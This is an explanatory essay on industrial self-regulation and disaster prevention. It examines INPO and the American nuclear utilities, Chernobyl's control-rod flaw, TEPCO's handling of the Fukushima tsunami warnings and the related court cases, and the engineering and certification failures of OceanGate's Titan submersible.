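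A shared danger does not necessarily make each company careful. Suppose there are 27 utilities, and an accident at any of them would cost each of them $1 billion. One utility could spend $30 million on a precaution that lowers its own chance of an accident by one percentage point. The precaution would reduce that utility's expected losses by only $10 million, so it will not buy it, but it would reduce the expected losses of all 27 by $270 million. The other 26 therefore have a strong reason to make it take the precaution. A shared interest in survival can make firms more careful than their individual interests would, provided they can put pressure on one another.

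Jack Devanney, a blogger critical of the NRC, gives a different explanation. According to Devanney, the utilities realised after Three Mile Island that the Price-Anderson Act had in effect bound them in a "suicide pact" by making them each other's insurers. Under the 1957 act, each reactor owner buys private insurance against harm to the public from a nuclear accident, and if the damage exceeds that coverage, all the owners contribute to the remainder. In return, the act caps the industry's liability.

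This explanation is doubtful for 1979 because the sums were small. Each owner had to contribute at most $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, far less than it would lose if its own plant had to close. Owners did not have to pay even that after Three Mile Island, because private insurance covered all the claims. Congress later raised the contribution to well over $100 million per reactor, so owners now have more to lose from one another's accidents. The cap on liability, like the one for offshore oil spills, weakens each owner's reason to be careful. In 1979 the cap was $560 million, and a large release of radiation could have done many times that much damage.

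### How the inspectorate works

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. The utilities were already planning a body to do this, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), although no law required it. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, and according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they gave INPO ample authority to press individual members to change.

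INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some team members are on loan from other utilities, so a shift supervisor may be watched by someone who does the same job elsewhere. The team observes the work, compares it with standards the industry helped to write, and describes its findings to the company's top executives at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

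INPO does not publish the grades, but the chief executives of the other utilities learn them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that these executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face the others, whose businesses he is endangering. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told the reporter that he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about its coal-fired units. The arrangement gives chief executives the kind of knowledge that Citigroup's had lacked.

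The utilities also have money at stake through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer they jointly own that covers damage to their plants and the cost of buying replacement electricity. NEIL insists on seeing INPO's reports, and James Ellis, a former president of INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that hold members to account. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. As co-owners of NEIL, careful utilities help pay for a careless one's accident and benefit when NEIL charges that utility more.

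Ellis also attributes INPO's success partly to its independence from its members and its own board. But the utilities pay for INPO, and its board consists of utility chief executives. An INPO executive says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that they "expect us to be demanding". This resembles the conflict of interest of Boeing's authorized representatives, but they were judging their own employer, whereas an INPO inspector judges one utility on behalf of all the others. The system is weaker against a fault that every member shares, because no member then has a reason to complain.

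### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how this pressure worked on a company that resisted it. INPO's letters are normally secret, but at INPO's request the utility, Philadelphia Electric, sent the NRC one that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to the company's board. In sending it, Austin (1988) admitted on the company's behalf that management had failed to correct the problems.

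INPO's inspectors had found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant in December 1984. They told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront poor work and expected their superiors to overrule them if they did. A year later they came back early and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods, Pate went to Philadelphia to speak privately to the two top executives. He was particularly concerned that nobody had trained the operators on similar incidents at other plants.

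The NRC was complaining too, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. Philadelphia Electric drew up two improvement programmes in turn. INPO saw some progress in October 1986 and raised the grade to 4.

Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The company's own inquiry heard allegations that almost all of them had slept or been inattentive at some point. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had correctly diagnosed lax supervision, but its visits had not revealed how bad things were, perhaps because people behave better when inspectors are present. Six General Electric engineers, hired by the company to make the operators more professional, told the NRC about the sleeping after reporting it to management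 without success.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives the legal reason for the order: the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. INPO could not have issued such an order. The company at first refused Pate's request to see the records of its inquiry, and he had to argue that a safety organisation had an inherent right to them.

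But INPO kept up the pressure after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric said the trouble was confined to one plant and replaced the people who ran it, while INPO blamed headquarters. At an exit meeting in October 1987, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, why the inspectors were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. The following January, Pate wrote to the board that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable, and called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies of the letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and NEIL. Philadelphia Electric's top two executives left their posts that year.

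The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That figure includes the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest the NRC had imposed. Losing two reactors for two years could deter a large utility in a way the fine hardly could have. In the 27 months between INPO's first warning and the shutdown, peer pressure alone had produced only promises. Its strongest effects came after the regulator acted.

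### Did the plants become safer?

By most measures, American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. In 1980 they generated less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, but since the early 2000s they have generated about 90 percent. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor to less than one. The shutdown rate is a better safety measure than the injury rates BP relied on, because each shutdown tests the emergency equipment, and the accident at Three Mile Island began with one.

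No American power reactor has melted its fuel since Three Mile Island, over more than 4,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If such accidents happened on average once every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 would be about 2 percent. The risk is therefore probably lower than that, but we can't estimate how high it used to be from a single accident in the industry's early years.

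It is much harder to say how much of this was due to INPO. Rees interviewed well over a hundred people and concluded that INPO had been a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. But the NRC also placed its own inspectors at the plants and demanded better training, clearer emergency procedures and new instruments. Operators gained experience, and owners had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to use as a comparison. INPO also keeps its reports secret, which makes independent study harder, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico objects that it leaves no public record of the kind the NRC must keep.

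INPO probably deserves some credit of its own, because it examines how a company is managed, which the NRC mostly does not. Management turned out to be the main problem at Peach Bottom. INPO also circulates lessons from incidents at one plant to all the others, as should have happened with Dunn's memo.

### Davis-Besse again

In June 1985, more than five years after INPO's founding, the Davis-Besse plant lost the water supply that carried heat away from its reactor. An operator's error and several equipment failures made matters worse, but the crew restored the supply in time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC estimated that the top of the core could otherwise have been exposed within 37 minutes.

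In March 2002, workers repairing cracked tubes in the reactor's lid found a hole beside one of them. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much faster than Three Mile Island did, and keeping the core cool would have depended on the emergency pumps.

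There had been plenty of signs of the damage. Rust-coloured acid deposits were visible on the lid during an inspection in 2000, and rust was clogging filters in the reactor building so quickly that staff had to keep replacing them. In 1990, engineers had proposed cutting openings to make the lid easier to inspect and clean, but managers repeatedly put the work off. Staff had come to treat boric acid on the lid as an ordinary nuisance, a clear example of normalization of deviance. Neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspectors at the plant uncovered the damage.

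The regulator, the NRC, came close to finding it. In 2001, after other plants had discovered cracked tubes, the NRC asked owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant down but agreed to a compromise date in February. Its inspector general later found that the agency had agreed largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown.

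Waiting cost far more. Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, and the company paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC about its earlier inspections. INPO responded in 2004 with its *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, which calls Three Mile Island the industry's "first significant wake-up call". The need for another one 23 years later suggests that the industry's vigilance had faded, as disaster myopia would predict. Still, Davis-Besse was one plant among about a hundred, and nobody was hurt.

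### Why self-regulation worked here

People have since proposed copies of INPO for other industries, including oil drilling and AI. Much of its success depended on circumstances that another industry may not share:

- **The disaster had already happened.** Before 1979 the utilities had the same interest in survival and no INPO. They needed to see a reactor destroyed and its owner nearly bankrupted, in an accident that killed nobody at the time.
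- **One company's accident threatened all of them.** A utility could not gain from a rival's disaster, as Airbus could gain from Boeing's.
- **The utilities barely competed.** Most were regional monopolies, and state regulators usually let them recover the cost of safety from customers. They could share their mistakes without helping a rival. By 2002 some states, including Ohio, had opened electricity generation to competition, which may have made FirstEnergy more reluctant to stop its reactor.
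- **Members could judge one another.** There were only a few dozen of them, running similar machines with known ways of failing, so an experienced operator could walk into another plant and recognise poor work.
- **No member could easily leave.** A utility cannot move a reactor abroad, and it needs insurance to run one.
- **A regulator could close the plant.** Philadelphia Electric argued with INPO for years, but it had to obey the NRC. William Reilly, who co-chaired the National Commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, said that any INPO for oil companies would have to come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

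## Chernobyl and Fukushima

Competition explains part of what the banks and Boeing did, but it cannot explain Chernobyl. The Soviet state owned the plant, designed its reactors and employed the officials who inspected them. It had no shareholders or competitors. On 26 April 1986 a safety test destroyed the plant's fourth reactor, and the emergency shutdown system probably made the accident worse. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, a report by the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

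### A brake that first accelerated

In a reactor, atoms release neutrons when they split, and those neutrons split more atoms. Operators slow this chain reaction by pushing in rods that absorb neutrons, and speed it up by pulling them out. At Chernobyl the cooling water absorbed some neutrons too, so the reaction sped up when water left the core or boiled into steam.

Most of the control rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing section. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the designers used it to keep water out of the space a withdrawn rod left behind, which gave the rod more effect when it came back. But the graphite was shorter than the core, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water remained below it. Lowering the rod was meant to slow the reaction, but as it began its 18-second descent, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at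 the bottom of the core sped up until the absorbing section arrived.

This did little harm as long as enough other rods were already partly in the core. According to a Soviet commission's report, which the IAEA printed with its own, an emergency shutdown slowed the reaction strongly with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, but sped it up for the first eight seconds with only seven. The operating rules required at least 15.

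The test that night was meant to find out whether the plant's turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it spun to a stop after a power cut. The plan called for the reactor to produce 700 megawatts of heat, but its power had dropped to 30, and the operators could bring it back only to 200. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, but they went ahead with the test. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International.

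Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. It may have begun because the pumps were slowing down, which made more of the water boil. The IAEA thought the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor". Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who had his own conduct to defend, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the automatic controls had coped with the slowing pumps without a rise in power. That would make the rods a larger cause. The IAEA did not think the order of events mattered much, because any of several design faults could have destroyed the reactor.

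### What the designers knew

Engineers discovered the effect in late 1983 while starting up Chernobyl's Unit 4 and a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The effect helped destroy Unit 4 less than two and a half years later.

The design's scientific manager warned that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief design engineer informed the other plants. He said he would change the rods and limit how many operators could withdraw completely, but he never changed the rods, and the limit never reached the plants' operating instructions. "Apparently the matter was forgotten," the IAEA wrote. Even the limit he proposed would have been too loose. The Soviet commission calculated that it would still have let operators run the reactor with only three to five rods' worth of absorber in the core.

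In 1975, eleven years before the Chernobyl disaster, an accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect, although a ministry commission understood that the design was at fault. Scientists recommended a faster shutdown system the next year, but nobody told the people running the other plants the real cause of the accident.

The authorities announced the main technical remedies less than a month and a half after the Chernobyl accident, so the engineers had evidently known what to do. These remedies doubled the minimum number of control rods in the core to 30 and stopped operators from fully withdrawing most rods. A new emergency system, added later, inserted its rods within 2.5 seconds.

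It is harder to say why the designers had not acted. Many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the Soviet commission supposed that the designers had never calculated what the fault could cause. Like the manufacturer of the reactor at Three Mile Island, they had the right information but did not see how urgent it was.

The need to produce electricity also influenced the design. Plants of this type were to supply a large share of the power in their regions, so the designers built a system that responded to most emergencies by lowering the power in controlled steps and keeping the plant running, instead of stopping the reactor abruptly. The IAEA added that the Soviet regulator was too weak to counter "pressures for production". A state can create such pressure without a market, because managers with a production target also lose by stopping the plant.

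### Blaming the crew

In August 1986 Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking the rules. The agency's advisers found this plausible and published a report based on it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear experts, who were trying to assure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries, also endorsed the emphasis on human error.

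The 1992 report withdrew much of this. The operators had not broken a ban on running the reactor below 700 megawatts, because no such ban existed. They had switched off the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's permission, as the test plan required. They had also disabled an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as normal procedure required at low power.

The operators did break the rule about keeping 15 rods' worth of absorber in the core. But the computer that calculated this figure was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so. The operators thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread, and did not know that breaking it could make the shutdown system increase the reactor's power. The IAEA still criticised them harshly for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different condition from the one planned.

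Everyone in the Chernobyl control room was risking their own life, so they had a strong reason to press the emergency shutdown button if they thought something was wrong. But they had no way of knowing that the button was dangerous.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a private company with shareholders. Unlike the crew at Chernobyl, some of its senior people had read a warning of the danger.

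A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. The three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, but as at Three Mile Island, their fuel still needed cooling. The earthquake had cut off outside power, so cooling depended on the plant's diesel generators. The tsunami peaked at the plant 51 minutes after the earthquake. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached 14 metres. It flooded the generators, the seawater pumps and most of the batteries.

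Workers then had to find their way by torchlight, using an accident manual with pages missing from its diagrams. Fuel damage began in Unit 1 that evening, in Unit 3 on 13 March and in Unit 2 on 14 March. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade". Parliament had set up the commission, the first of its kind in Japan's constitutional history, and it interviewed 1,167 people. The commission also suspected that the earthquake itself had damaged Unit 1 and caused a small leak of cooling water, but it could not prove this because nobody could get inside the reactors to look. It accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami because it was easier to call unexpected.

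### Why TEPCO waited

In 2002 a Japanese government earthquake research body warned in a long-term assessment that a powerful earthquake could send a very large tsunami toward the plant. The commission found that by 2006 both TEPCO and its regulator knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, and that a somewhat smaller one could wreck the seawater pumps and damage the fuel. TEPCO took no protective steps against either.

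In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, the Japanese law professor Hamabe writes that TEPCO, the plant's operator, was considering tsunami defences by 2008. He writes that its executives had read the 2002 assessment, asked for further evaluation and put off acting for at least two years. In his view, they went out of their way to find experts whose opinions would justify the delay and save money immediately. *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports that employees had asked for protective measures, and that senior executives delayed and rejected them even after the company's executive committee had approved them.

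Some protection could have been simple. TEPCO's shareholders later argued that the company could have put an emergency power source on higher ground, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025). One air-cooled generator survived the flood and kept Unit 6 powered, though that unit was already shut down for inspection.

TEPCO was probably worried about more than the cost of a wall or a generator. The commission found that when anyone raised the risk of a tsunami, the company considered only whether it might have to suspend its reactors or would be in a weaker position if sued. If TEPCO had admitted that a larger tsunami was possible, it would also have been admitting that its running reactors were not safe enough. Opponents could have quoted the admission in court, and TEPCO might have had to stop generating power until the defences were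 ready.

TEPCO's opponents included some of its own shareholders, who had been campaigning against new nuclear plants since a pump failed at Fukushima in 1989. Managers could easily picture the trouble that would soon follow an admission, while the tsunami might not come during any of their careers. Disaster myopia would have made waiting seem more reasonable with each year that passed without one.

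TEPCO also did not bear the whole loss. According to Hamabe, it would probably have gone bankrupt after the accident without taxpayers' money from the government. I found no evidence in the commission's summary that executives were counting on a rescue beforehand. The commission did describe TEPCO's management style as "based on the government taking final responsibility", but it was referring to how decisions were made in the emergency, not to who would pay.

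### A regulator that asked the operators first

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The commission used the term for Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA had less expertise than the companies it supervised, and whenever it planned a new rule, it asked them what they intended to do.

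For example, NISA told the operators that they did not need to plan for a station blackout, in which a plant loses power from both outside lines and its own generators. It said that a blackout was unlikely and that other safeguards existed. It then asked the operators to write the report explaining why they did not need a plan. NISA ignored several requests for documents about this exchange, and the commission had to use its legal powers to get them. When the blackout came in 2011, so little had been prepared that the commission thought the workers could not have changed the outcome.

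NISA was equally relaxed about earthquakes. TEPCO knew it had to strengthen its reactors to meet new guidelines, but NISA let the company decide when. By March 2011 TEPCO had done none of the required work on Units 1 to 3. NISA also failed to pass on measures that the United States had ordered at its own plants after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. The commission wrote that the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them.

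TEPCO took an active part in this, opposing new rules and dragging out negotiations through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' trade body. American utilities had used INPO to put pressure on one another, but in this case Japanese utilities used a joint organisation to put pressure on the regulator. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which reviewed the earlier inquiries, quotes the parliamentary report's description of TEPCO's governance as "bureaucratic, lacking autonomy and a sense of responsibility".

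The rules have since become harder to put off. In 2025 TEPCO was preparing to restart its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant but was years late in building the severe-accident facilities required there. According to CNIC, it decided to start Unit 6 before Unit 7 because Unit 7 would have had to shut down again when its deadline for those facilities passed that October. Stricter rules have not made every operator candid. *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that two senior executives of a Japanese nuclear company resigned in September 2026 amid a scandal over tampered earthquake data.

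### The plant at Onagawa

Another utility, Tohoku Electric, had a nuclear plant on higher ground at Onagawa that was hit by the same tsunami and did not melt down. Japanese people built and ran that plant too, which is a problem for one popular explanation of the disaster, which blames Japanese culture. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the parliamentary commission, called Fukushima a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. He thought that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same.

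Regulatory capture does not explain the difference either, since both companies answered to the same regulator and both would have suffered from a meltdown. The height of the ground probably matters most, but that leaves open why one plant was built higher. Its builders may have taken tsunamis more seriously, or they may have chosen the site for other reasons. One cautious decision can also protect a plant for decades after the people who made it have retired, even if the company is no more careful in general. With only two plants to compare, it is difficult to tell whether the safer one survived because of foresight or luck.

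Onagawa shows that a plant on that coast could survive the tsunami. Neither the regulator nor an interest in its own survival had made TEPCO reach the same level of protection.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

Japanese courts have spent more than a decade on this question. Campaigners filed a criminal complaint in 2012, but prosecutors declined to act on it. A citizens' panel that reviews such decisions voted twice to prosecute the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two other former executives, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro. The charges concerned, among other things, the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation.

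The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019 because it doubted that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough. The Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023. This conflicted with a 2022 civil ruling against the same men, as The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* noted. Katsumata died in October 2024, and on 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals of the other two. It held that the assessment would not have made people see a giant tsunami as a realistic possibility.

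Shareholders brought the civil case to make the executives repay TEPCO for its losses. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, or more than $90 billion. No other court had held TEPCO's former executives liable, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*. The four could not conceivably have paid that much, so the threat of such a judgment could not have made them weigh the full harm of an accident.

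On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court cancelled the order. It found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Hamabe wrote in July 2025 that the case had gone to the Supreme Court.

Both civil courts judged the same document. The District Court considered it a credible scientific warning from a government body, and held that directors who ran something as dangerous as a nuclear plant had to take more care than the law's minimum. The High Court treated it as one opinion among many, and noted that the government's own disaster planners had not adopted it. Hamabe sides with the District Court. He fears that directors will learn from the High Court's ruling that they can ignore a serious risk if it does not seem imminent.

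The High Court also said that TEPCO's present directors might be held liable if a similar accident happened again. This is fair to individuals, who now know what a tsunami can do, but it means there may be no one to hold liable for the first disaster of its kind.

Evacuees have fared differently, because they sued TEPCO itself and the state. Courts have repeatedly made the company pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022, with one judge dissenting, that the state was not liable. In January 2026 the court dismissed appeals in nine more of these cases, according to *The State of Fukushima’s Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

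In September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay some of the 221 plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total, out of the 2.9 billion they had all sought (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). It cleared the state because it found that regulating TEPCO would hardly have prevented the accident. On 16 October 2026, the Sendai High Court also ordered TEPCO to pay compensation, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). More than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May 2026.

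### Judging with hindsight

The High Court had a point, because after a disaster the one warning that came true stands out from the expert opinions that did not mention the danger. People easily forget how uncertain that warning looked at the time. Companies receive many alarming forecasts, and most of them do not come true. Chernobyl is a clearer case because engineers had measured the fault on the reactor that it helped to destroy, while TEPCO's executives had a disputed forecast.

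But a court has to decide whether a warning was strong enough to make someone blameworthy, and a criminal court demands more certainty than a civil one. A company deciding whether to buy a generator doesn't have to settle that question. Suppose an executive in 2008 gave the assessment only a one in ten chance of being right, and that if it was right, a tsunami high enough to flood the plant would come about once a century. The chance of a flood over another 20 years of operation would then be a little under 2 percent. With a potential loss of 13.3 trillion yen, the company could justify spending up to about 240 billion yen on a measure certain to prevent the disaster. These probabilities are invented, but they show that an executive could have thought the warning was probably wrong and still had good reason to act on it.

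The claim that a firm's interest in survival makes outside rules unnecessary fails whichever court was right. If the District Court was right, TEPCO's leaders had a credible warning of a disaster that could ruin the company and did not act in time. If the High Court was right, they could not have recognised the danger, so wanting the company to survive did not help them avoid it.

If nobody could have foreseen the tsunami, as the High Court concluded, regulators could not have ordered protection from it either. But operators can prepare a plant for a total loss of electricity without predicting whether an earthquake, a flood or a fire will cause it. NISA had considered requiring such preparations, but it let the operators write the justification for not requiring them.

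## The Titan submersible, whose chief executive was on board

In the other disasters, most of the people who had made the important decisions were somewhere safe. Workers on BP's rig and in Chernobyl's control room risked their lives, but they had not designed the equipment or set the policy. One could therefore object that these cases are weak tests of whether an interest in survival prevents disasters, because leaders would have taken more care if their own lives had been at risk.

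Stockton Rush ran OceanGate, a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down in the North Atlantic. He guided the design of the company's submersible, the Titan, and often piloted it, so his own life depended on its safety. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded on its way to the wreck, killing Rush and the four people with him.

The U.S. Coast Guard published the results of its investigation in August 2025. The investigation's chair called the deaths preventable, and the main causes included inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, according to Sea Technology's *USCG Report*. The Coast Guard also found that Rush had ignored safety warnings and skirted regulations, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*. Much of the engineering evidence comes from the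 U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (June 2026).

### Why the hull could weaken

At the depth of the Titanic, the water pressure is nearly 380 times the air pressure at the surface. Deep-diving submersibles usually carry people in a steel or titanium sphere, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. Rush wanted room for five people in a craft light enough to launch from many kinds of ship. OceanGate therefore built a cylinder of carbon fibre (carbon threads set in hardened resin) with a titanium dome at each end. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada knew of no other carbon-fibre hull that had taken people into the deep ocean.

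Carbon fibre is strong for its weight, but its strength depends on how well the builder lays and bonds the threads. Calculations that assume a perfect hull can therefore be badly wrong for a real one. An early analysis predicted that OceanGate's cylinder would collapse at about 13,200 metres, but a one-third scale model collapsed at about 4,200. The company finished a full-size hull in 2018, found a crack in it the following year, and scrapped it.

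The analysis predicted that the replacement would collapse at about 7,500 metres. Two more scale models failed at 3,000 and 3,300 metres, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, though the NTSB gives lower figures. Wrinkles in the fibre had weakened both. The contractor Electroimpact then insisted on making the full-size cylinder in five one-inch layers and hardening each one before adding the next. OceanGate objected to the cost, so Electroimpact paid it. To save money, OceanGate did not build a scale model by this method.

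OceanGate put the new hull through four pressure tests in early 2021, the deepest at a pressure equivalent to 4,200 metres, and began diving to the Titanic that summer. Engineers normally put full-scale hulls of a new material through hundreds or thousands of test cycles without anyone inside.

The new hull had wrinkles too. Workers ground them flat, which cut some of the fibres, and there were gaps in the glue between the layers. Each dive squeezed and released the hull, so damage could build up around these flaws. When the glue fails, the layers separate, which engineers call delamination. Separated layers buckle more easily for the same reason that two loose one-inch boards bend four times as far as a single two-inch board under the same weight.

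The Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested material trimmed from the end of the hull. Around the circumference, the material could bear only about 11 percent more than its working load, while the standard OceanGate had adopted required 25 percent. The board also calculated that a flawless cylinder of the same design would have used up less than 0.00001 percent of its life by the last dive. OceanGate's calculations may have been right for the hull it designed, but the company never checked whether the hull it built matched that design.

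### Listening for cracks

Rush relied on hearing the hull weaken before it failed. Carbon fibres make a noise when they break, and eight sensors inside the Titan counted the louder noises. The pilot's display turned yellow after about 30 of these noises in one dive and red after about 50, at which point he had to abort. When a contractor asked how OceanGate had modelled the wear from repeated dives, the company answered that this system would detect damage as it happened.

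There was some evidence for the idea. People on board had heard cracking sounds before OceanGate found the crack in its 2018 hull, and in one test of a scale model the monitoring data had let the company stop before the model collapsed. But OceanGate had made those hulls by other methods. It had never tested a hull made like the new one to failure, so it did not know what noises, if any, would come before a collapse. Three of the eight sensors recorded nothing on the 2022 dives for which data survive, and the crew could not tell during a dive whether a silent sensor was broken.

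A warning would also have had to come early to be much use, because the Titan took about two and a half hours to surface from the Titanic. On the last dive, the crew sent a message that they had dropped two weights, and the hull failed within ten seconds. The NTSB considers dropping the weights a routine step to slow the descent, while the Transportation Safety Board of Canada points out that OceanGate's procedures called for it much closer to the seabed. The implosion destroyed the sensor data, so we don't know whether Rush had any warning.

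### Why OceanGate refused certification

Ships and submersibles can get a certificate from a classification society, a private body that reviews the design, watches important tests and inspects the vessel at intervals. OceanGate planned to have the Titan certified but gave up in 2018. Its first director of engineering told investigators that Stockton Rush, the chief executive, had thought certification would take too long and was "extremely pressured for funding". Rush told a critic in the industry that it was "too expensive" and "not doable".

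In 2019 the company gave a more principled reason on its website, arguing that certification could not ensure safety because inspectors came once a year at best and could not make sure the crew followed procedures on every dive. This is true, but a weak hull can fail even when the crew follows every procedure.

OceanGate took procedures seriously. Its staff held safety briefings, and before each dive everyone stopped for five minutes to think about what they might have missed. Employees on the last expedition thought the biggest hazard was ferrying people in small boats. Like BP, the company paid attention to everyday accidents but understood much less about the rare accident that could kill everybody.

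American law required the Coast Guard to inspect any submersible like the Titan that carried even one paying passenger. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", gave them small jobs and never arranged an inspection. According to a former technician who questioned this, Rush said that if the Coast Guard became a problem he would "buy himself a congressman". The company also applied to register the Titan in the Bahamas but dropped the application after officials there said they required certification, which left the Titan without registration in any country.

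### The warnings

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of operations inspected the first full-size hull before his department took it over. He reported visible gaps and delamination in pieces cut from its ends, and asked for a full inspection before anyone dived in it. He also wanted proof that the window could withstand the pressure. The window's manufacturer had rated it to about 650 metres and recommended more tests, which OceanGate skipped to save money.

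OceanGate dismissed the director within days. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that it did so because he disagreed with Rush about safety. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency but withdrew the complaint after OceanGate sued him. Coast Guard and agency officials could not recall contacting each other about the case.

In March 2018 a committee of submersible specialists at the Marine Technology Society, an international industry group, drafted a letter to Rush. The letter expressed "unanimous concern" and warned that OceanGate's experimental approach could have results ranging from minor to catastrophic, with serious consequences for the whole industry. Dozens of people signed it. The committee never formally sent it, but the committee's chair told Rush its contents, including a recommendation to test a prototype with a classification society watching.

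Like the American nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island, these specialists could all suffer from one company's accident. But the specialists could only try to persuade Rush. "We want you to do it right," one witness, Kohnen, said at the Coast Guard's hearing, according to Fortune (2024).

The next year, OceanGate found the crack in the hull. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's expedition, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. But it also cancelled the expedition, tested the hull, scrapped it and postponed the following year's trip. Rush could evidently accept that a hull was unsafe when he had clear enough proof.

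On 15 July 2022, as the Titan was surfacing from its 80th dive, people inside it and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. Passengers and staff were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan made three more dives in the next eight days, two of them to the Titanic.

OceanGate missed a clue in its data. Besides the microphones, the Titan had gauges that measured how much the hull deformed. A sound hull should deform by the same amount with each extra hundred metres of depth. After the bang, readings from some gauges no longer followed this pattern near the surface. OceanGate plotted the readings against time, which made dives hard to compare. When the NTSB plotted them against depth, it saw the change. It concluded that the hull had probably delaminated and that OceanGate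 should have retired it at once.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada was more cautious about the bang because OceanGate had not inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards. But the board found a similar change. On a dive in August 2021, one gauge's reading rose 21 percent faster in the first few hundred metres than over the whole dive. On a dive four days after the bang, the difference was 98 percent.

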